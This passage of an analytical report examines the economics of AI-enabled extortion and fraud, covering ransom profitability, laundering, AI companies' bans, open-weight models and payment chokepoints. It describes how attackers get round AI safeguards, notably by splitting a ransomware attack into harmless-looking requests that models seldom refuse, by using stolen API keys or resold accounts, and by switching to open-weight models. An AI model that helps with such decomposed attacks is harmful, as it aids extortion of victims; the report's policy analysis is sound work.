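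Those people have to know about the risk before it can deter them. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that showed warnings to people who searched online for denial-of-service attacks. The campaign ran from December 2017 to June 2018 and cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Extortionists have more to gain than people who buy denial-of-service attacks and might ignore such warnings, but testing them on people who search for AI attack tools would be cheap.

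### Taking a larger share of each ransom

If police and launderers between them took half of each ransom instead of a quarter, attacks on well-off victims would still be profitable.

| Cost of an attempt | Share lost after payment | Profit, $400,000 victim | Profit, $20,000 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | $7,000 | −$1,550 |
| $2,000 | 50% | $4,000 | −$1,700 |
| $200 | 25% | $8,800 | $250 |
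| $200 | 50% | $5,800 | $100 |

At the old cost of $2,000 per attempt, the higher loss cuts the attacker's profit from the larger victim by 43%. At $200 per attempt, the higher loss raises the smallest ransom worth pursuing from about $8,900 to $13,300. That would protect some small firms, but not the one that would pay $20,000.

Even a 50% loss would be hard to impose. AudiA6, the laundering service that police closed in June 2026, charged at most 10%, and known recoveries are a tiny share of ransoms. If each attempt costs $200, attackers would have to lose more than 67% of the ransom before the small victim became unprofitable, and more than 98% for the large one.

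A fixed cost for each payment would protect small firms more efficiently. Suppose exchanges made false accounts so hard to keep that cashing out any ransom cost an extra $5,000. In the base case, 3% of attempts end in payment, so this would cut the expected profit per attempt by $150. The profit from the small victim would fall from $250 to $100, the same drop as if half of every ransom were lost, while the profit from the large victim would fall by less than 2%.

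Closing a payment route can hurt criminals even when they find another. In 2017, PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters. Vu and colleagues report that the booters' revenue dropped significantly and that they moved to cryptocurrency. Ransomware groups already use cryptocurrency, so they don't depend on a similarly convenient payment route that a single company could close.

### When there are too many payments to trace

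Suppose an investigative team can trace 50 ransoms a year. The team would cover $20 million in payments if each ransom were $400,000, but only $1 million if each were $20,000. A police force that ranks cases by the money at stake may never open the small ones, even though a $20,000 ransom can hurt a small firm more than a much larger ransom hurts a big company.

Even when ransoms are small, each payment still gives investigators another chance to identify the crew. Under the base-case assumptions, a crew that makes 100 attempts a month collects three ransoms a month, or 36 a year. If each payment carried an independent 1% chance of exposing the crew, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 30%. A crew making ten attempts a month would collect three or four ransoms a year, and its chance of exposure would be less than 4%. Investigators can make use of the larger number of payments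 by grouping those that share addresses or a cash-out service, instead of treating every victim as a separate case. This requires victims to report small ransoms, and the British plan exempts small businesses from reporting.

AI could help with the grouping by suggesting matches between deposits and withdrawals, reading seized chat logs, and drafting requests to exchanges for account records. But a wrong match could lead to an innocent person's money being frozen, so investigators would have to check each match.

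AI also can't speed up some of the work. Suppose a case takes ten days, with six spent following the money and four spent on legal requests and preparing evidence. If AI cut the tracing time to almost nothing, the team could handle about two and a half times as many cases. But if ransoms fell from $400,000 to $20,000, it would need to handle 20 times as many to cover the same amount of money. Tracing each small payment separately is therefore unlikely to keep pace with automated extortion, even with much better tools.

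### How AI companies can refuse attackers

A closed AI model runs on its developer's computers, so every request passes through a system the developer controls. The developer can check customers' identities, train the model to refuse harmful requests, block requests with a separate filter, and ban accounts that show signs of crime. It can also share indicators, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, with other companies and the police.

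These controls mainly raise c in the profit equation, because a blocked attacker must find another account, use a weaker model or do the work by hand. They can also lower s if the substitute is worse at breaking in, and raise F if the company's records help police identify the attacker.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the most detailed figures on what criminals were doing. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

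| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation, which is a good time to stop them because there may not yet be a victim. But banning an account doesn't remove code that the model has already written for its user. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it may not represent criminals who hid their purpose better.

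The balance may be shifting towards live attacks. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic's later report, on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes several cases where it banned attackers after they had done serious harm. ShinyHunters affiliates had already taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and had used another company's systems to reach about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often it acts too late. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred criminals, or some misuse may have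 escaped notice.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also banned people at the preparation stage. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose users were building password-stealing programs and remote-control software. The company linked the accounts to what appeared to be Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), but these include networks involved in propaganda and scams as well as hacking.

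Sharing information between companies can start an investigation that neither would have begun alone. For example, a lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). However, indicators that identify a particular piece of malware become less useful if AI can rewrite the malware as soon as a security product detects it. Payment details and patterns of behaviour are harder for attackers to change.

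Refusals have a different weakness, because an attack can be split into requests that each look harmless. Raz and colleagues, who built the prototype of AI-run ransomware, gave the model one small task at a time and worded each as an ordinary request. The model was never given the whole plan and seldom refused. They still ran their tests on open-weight models, partly because commercial providers block such work and suspend accounts. Filters that check a whole sequence of requests should catch more than a model judging each request separately.

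### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Criminals who can't open an account can use someone else's. Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model for free, and their activity appears to come from the key's owner. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Thieves also sell keys to resellers, who offer cheap access and replace each key when it stops working.

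Bans add little to an attacker's costs unless they come quickly. If each attempt costs $200, a control would have to add more than $250 per attempt to make the $20,000 victim unprofitable. A replacement account that costs $500 and lasts for 100 attempts adds only $5 to each. The company would have to ban the account after two attempts to add $250 to each. Identity checks at sign-up could make replacement accounts more expensive, but they don't stop a thief who uses a genuine customer's key. Anthropic says its systems can require identity checks when they detect signs of abuse such as unauthorised resale.

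Buyers in the resale market also have reason to distrust sellers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole customers' login details for sale to other resellers. Police or AI companies could increase this distrust by running fake resellers, as British police did with fake booters. Large resellers are also better takedown targets than the lone attackers they supply, because each one serves many users.

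### What open-weight models replace

The developer of an open-weight model can't ban its users, because they run the model on computers they own or rent. Users can also remove the refusals it was trained to give. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

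*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

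The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the 11th step and then stalled. The network also had no defenders, so these results don't show that the model could take over a well-protected company. But the NCSC found that the attackers it saw in late 2026 were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and a model several months behind the best may be good enough to do that.

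The cost of running these models is no obstacle to attackers. AISI estimated that a long run of the simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either Claude model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

In July 2026, Walton told Axios that hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which require technical skill and computing power. By November, the NCSC said cheap open models partly explained the autumn's attacks. Criminals can also combine closed and open models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system that ran on local models, so the system kept working after Anthropic banned the account. An extortionist could build attack software in the same way.

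### Where banned users go

The available evidence that users move to other accounts or models after AI bans comes from individual cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Some of the clearest cases involve AI developers that Anthropic accuses of secretly copying its models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

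Large companies have more money and staff than most extortionists, so these cases don't show what a lone criminal would do. But they do show that a control can either move the activity elsewhere, as banning accounts did, or make the actor settle for something else, as the stronger safeguards on Fable did with Zhipu.

Criminals may not need to move, since some already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different points in an operation. A company that sees an account become inactive can't tell whether the user has given up or is using another model.

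A better test could be modeled on the booter study, which followed visitors from seized sites to other booters. AI companies could compare the payment details and server addresses of banned users to see how many reappeared with a competitor. Researchers could track the price of resold accounts before and after a large wave of bans. A lasting rise would suggest that access had become scarcer. Neither method would detect someone who switched to an open-weight model on a private computer, so the test would also need data from incident responders on the tools attackers used.

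### A delay for defenders or a burden on everyone else

Supporters of restrictions argue that even a few months' delay is valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have unrestricted access to similar ones. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because a developer can relax its safeguards later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

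The delay helps only if the fixes reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. So a defender who finds a flaw first can still give attackers a head start by publishing the fix too long before the update is ready.

The opposing view is that determined criminals will find another model while legitimate users lose out. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that companies' guardrails will not work in the long term because smaller, cheaper open models will give the same help. AISI itself lists as benefits that organisations can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

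Even an accurate filter can stop more honest people than criminals. Suppose a million people use a model for security work and 1,000 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would block 900 criminals and nearly 10,000 legitimate users. Anthropic tries to reduce these wrongful blocks with a verification programme that lets defenders continue work that its filters might otherwise block. But defenders have to apply, which is easier for a large security company than for a volunteer who maintains free software.

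The case for restriction is strongest for new abilities that open models don't yet have, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, because software makers can use the delay to fix those flaws for all their customers at once. The case is much weaker for routine attacks on old weaknesses, where criminals already have substitutes. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so a firm that leaves known flaws open gains little from keeping the newest models from criminals.

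## Fraud and theft, where no ransom is negotiated

A ransomware victim knows about the crime and can refuse to pay. Backups, payment bans and negotiators' advice all work by influencing that decision, but victims of many other internet crimes never get to make it. In impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier, bank or investment adviser, for example, and the victim sends money believing the request is genuine. In account theft, a criminal gets control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet and moves the money without anyone's agreement.

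| Term | Ransomware | Impersonation fraud | Account or wallet theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Chance of breaking in | Chance of reaching the target, often with no break-in | Chance of getting control of the account |
| p | Chance that the victim agrees to pay | Chance that the target believes the story | No meaning |
| R | Ransom | Amount the victim sends | Balance within reach |
| l | Laundering fees and seizures | The same, plus transfers that banks freeze | The same as for fraud |

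As before, c is the cost of an attempt and F is the expected punishment. Backups can't recover stolen money, and a payment ban can't stop a payment that the victim believes is legitimate.

Removing p, the chance that a victim pays, can make a poor victim worth attacking. In the base case, an attempt to extort $20,000 loses $1,550 on average, because only 15% of victims pay. If a thief had the same one-in-five chance of emptying an account that held $20,000, with the same costs and losses, the thief would make an average profit of $1,000.

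### Ransomware's share of cybercrime

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints from the public. Ransomware accounts for less than 0.2% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65bn |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05bn |
| Tech-support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13bn |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $0.03bn |

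In business email compromise, criminals imitate or take over a business contact's email account to redirect a payment.

The ransomware figure is far too low. It works out at about $9,000 per complaint, whereas the mean payment in FinCEN's data was $497,000 per incident in 2024. The FBI says that some organisations report no loss, and that the total normally leaves out lost business, staff time and the cost of outside specialists. It also omits attacks that victims reported directly to FBI field offices.

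Even with better figures, ransomware would still rank well behind fraud. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms worldwide in 2025. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports its estimate that cryptocurrency scams took a record $17 billion, about 20 times as much. Many fraud victims never report the crime either. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a total seven times the FBI's, though any such estimate depends on guesses about victims who don't report. These comparisons leave out the cost of halted work, which is much of the harm from ransomware.

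### Spam and the banks behind it

Email spam costs almost nothing per message, so spammers can tolerate a very low response rate. Over 26 days in 2008, one network of hijacked computers tried to send nearly 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy something, one for every 12 million messages. If each sale had brought in $100, the campaign would have broken even at a cost of about $8 per million messages. More cautious recipients could have lowered the response rate further, but spammers could have made up for it by sending more.

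The shops that spammers advertised still had to collect their customers' money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and identified the organisations behind shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then bought from the shops and obtained bank details for 76 purchases.

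Thirteen banks handled those 76 purchases, and three of them provided payment services for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. That percentage is based on how much spam each shop sent rather than how much it sold, and on the assumption that each organisation used the same bank for all its sites, as nearly all the test purchases suggested.

Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A shop could buy a new web address for under $1 and rent a server for as little as $30 a month, but it needed a merchant account to accept cards, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days. They kept buying for another four months, during which many shops changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

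### What happened when brand owners complained

By late 2011, companies whose products the shops counterfeited had begun to exploit this weakness. An investigator would make a test purchase, trace the bank and complain to the card network. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the network then warned the bank, which had to dispute the complaint, stop the sales or face escalating fines.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases from 40 shop operators, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and completed 429 of them. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints, and in all but a few cases the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

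| What the operator did after an account closed | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further test purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced operators to change banks, which was expensive. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months, and an operator that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

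The software sellers suffered most. Of the 16 software accounts that closed after a complaint, six closures were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with four of 32 for medicines. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because it covered every seller and pursued each new account. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, dates the start of Microsoft's complaints to November 2011 in a set of slides. That month sellers announced that their bank had stopped working, and one participant in a Russian-speaking forum later wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

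A Latvian bank that several software sellers used also collapsed at about that time. The collapse may have caused some of the disruption, but it doesn't explain why accounts at other banks closed soon after complaints.

The surviving shops adapted. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of medicine purchases recorded under a false category rose from about 10% to nearly 50%. Some shops demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, which also drove away customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of its orders were now going through. By 2016, payment processors for such shops were filtering out suspected test purchases and sharing blacklists of investigators (McCoy, 2016).

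### Why cryptocurrency is harder to cut off

Some software sellers tried accepting Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but it didn't work. Their customers could buy software elsewhere with a card. Ransomware victims, by contrast, can't get the decryption key from another supplier, and victims of investment fraud often think that buying cryptocurrency is part of the investment.

Card payments pass through networks that can fine or expel a bank. Customers can dispute a charge months later, and the shop's bank is liable if the shop has vanished, so banks have a reason to avoid dishonest merchants. A bitcoin payment can go straight from the victim to the criminal's wallet, with no network operator to receive a complaint and no way to reverse the transfer.

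Exchanges can still freeze money that reaches them, but cash-out is less concentrated than spam payments were. The five largest services took 51% of traced ransomware money in 2025, whereas three banks handled payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of all illicit cryptocurrency laundering. These networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years, but one organisation can control many wallets, so there may be far fewer people to pursue.

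Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 84% of the investment-fraud losses reported to the FBI, but less than 3% of the losses from business email compromise. Business email compromise mostly uses bank transfers, so banks have a much better chance of stopping it.

### Does AI make scams more profitable?

Chainalysis found that scam operations whose wallets had links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for operations without such links, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

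The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that AI removed a staffing limit on romance and investment scams, which used to need trained people who could keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's language. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do this work, and that AI can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

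The Next Web also says that the AI-linked operations reached more people and persuaded a larger share of them to pay, but Chainalysis's figures don't establish the second claim. Those operations received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates $17 billion worth of bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* gives daily revenues of $4,838 and $518, or about $138 and $133 per transfer, so the extra income seems to come from more payments rather than larger ones. Nobody counted the people who were approached and didn't pay, so the scammers may have contacted more targets without being any more convincing.

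The comparison also can't show that AI caused the difference. Large operations have more money to spend on tools, and a scammer who used a free chatbot would count as having no link to AI.

In 2025, victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints to the FBI, with losses of $893 million. The mean loss was about $40,000, nearly twice that of other complaints, but much of the gap arises because many of the AI complaints concern investment fraud, where losses are typically large. Within individual types of fraud, mean losses were higher for AI complaints in some cases but not in others.

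| Type of fraud | Mean loss, AI mentioned | Mean loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, so a few large losses could explain that gap. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with no recorded losses.

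### Freezing, warning and reimbursing

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. It did this in 3,900 cases in 2025, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. These were cases where the FBI thought a freeze was possible, so the rate doesn't apply to fraud in general. The frozen money was equal to about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. That is still a much larger share than the three American seizures described earlier, which equaled roughly 0.1% of ransoms.

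Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account after fraudsters diverted more than $1.3 million from a house purchase in Missouri. A city government office in Oregon then sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

The FBI gives no comparable success rate for freezes at cryptocurrency exchanges. There are also no good published measurements of how well payment delays work on their own. In principle, a delay should help fraud victims more than ransomware victims, because it gives them time to realize they are being deceived.

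A warning can do the same. Under Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warns them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not known it was a scam. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, although nobody can know how much they would otherwise have sent. Ransomware has no equivalent, since its victims already know they are dealing with criminals.

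Britain has the best evidence on reimbursement. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund people tricked into sending certain bank transfers. The sending and receiving firms share the liability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The refunds give both firms a reason to block suspicious payments and close accounts that receive stolen money, though they don't take money back from the criminal.

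The consultancy Frontier Economics estimates in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that the rule cut losses over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams, and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most. The regulator commissioned the evaluation, so it has an interest in the result, but larger improvements at those firms are what one would expect if liability changed firms' behaviour.

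Refunds could make customers careless, much as insurance could make firms careless about ransomware. In data up to March 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious, even though victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams the rule covers.

The measured fall may overstate the benefit. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) warns that some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule. A scammer could, for example, persuade a victim to transfer money to the victim's own exchange account and then send cryptocurrency from there.

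### Would extortionists switch to fraud?

A criminal who has broken into a company's email can extort the company or send a false invoice. In the base case, extortion has a 15% chance of bringing in $400,000, for an expected $60,000 before laundering. The mean loss from business email compromise in the FBI's data is about $123,000, so a false invoice for that amount would bring in more if it had at least a 49% chance of success. If the payment rate for ransoms fell to 5%, a chance of about 16% would be enough. A lower payment rate therefore gives intruders a reason to switch to invoice fraud, although a patient one could send the invoice first and extort the company afterwards.

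The annual totals show little sign that this has happened on a large scale. Ransom payments in FinCEN's data fell by about $366 million in 2024. If many extortionists had moved to business email compromise, losses from it should have risen, but they fell by 6% that year. They rose by 10% in 2025, when ransom payments were roughly flat. The number of ransomware complaints grew in both years, so attackers don't seem to have abandoned extortion.

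Investment fraud losses rose by $2 billion in 2024. Even if all the revenue lost from ransomware had shifted to investment fraud, it would explain less than a fifth of that increase. The groups that run these scams also use different skills, since they win people's trust over weeks and don't need to break into a network.

But these totals are too large and incomplete to rule out a smaller shift. If extortionists had replaced $100 million of lost ransoms with fraud, that amount would be less than 1% of the losses reported to the FBI.

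Researchers would need to follow the criminals themselves. If they tracked affiliates' wallets after a takedown to measure lost income, they could also check whether money from fraud began to arrive. Seized chat logs could show whether affiliates had discussed moving from ransomware to other crimes. For fraud that uses bank transfers, incident responders could record how often intruders with the access needed for extortion redirected a payment instead, and whether this became more common as ransom payments fell.
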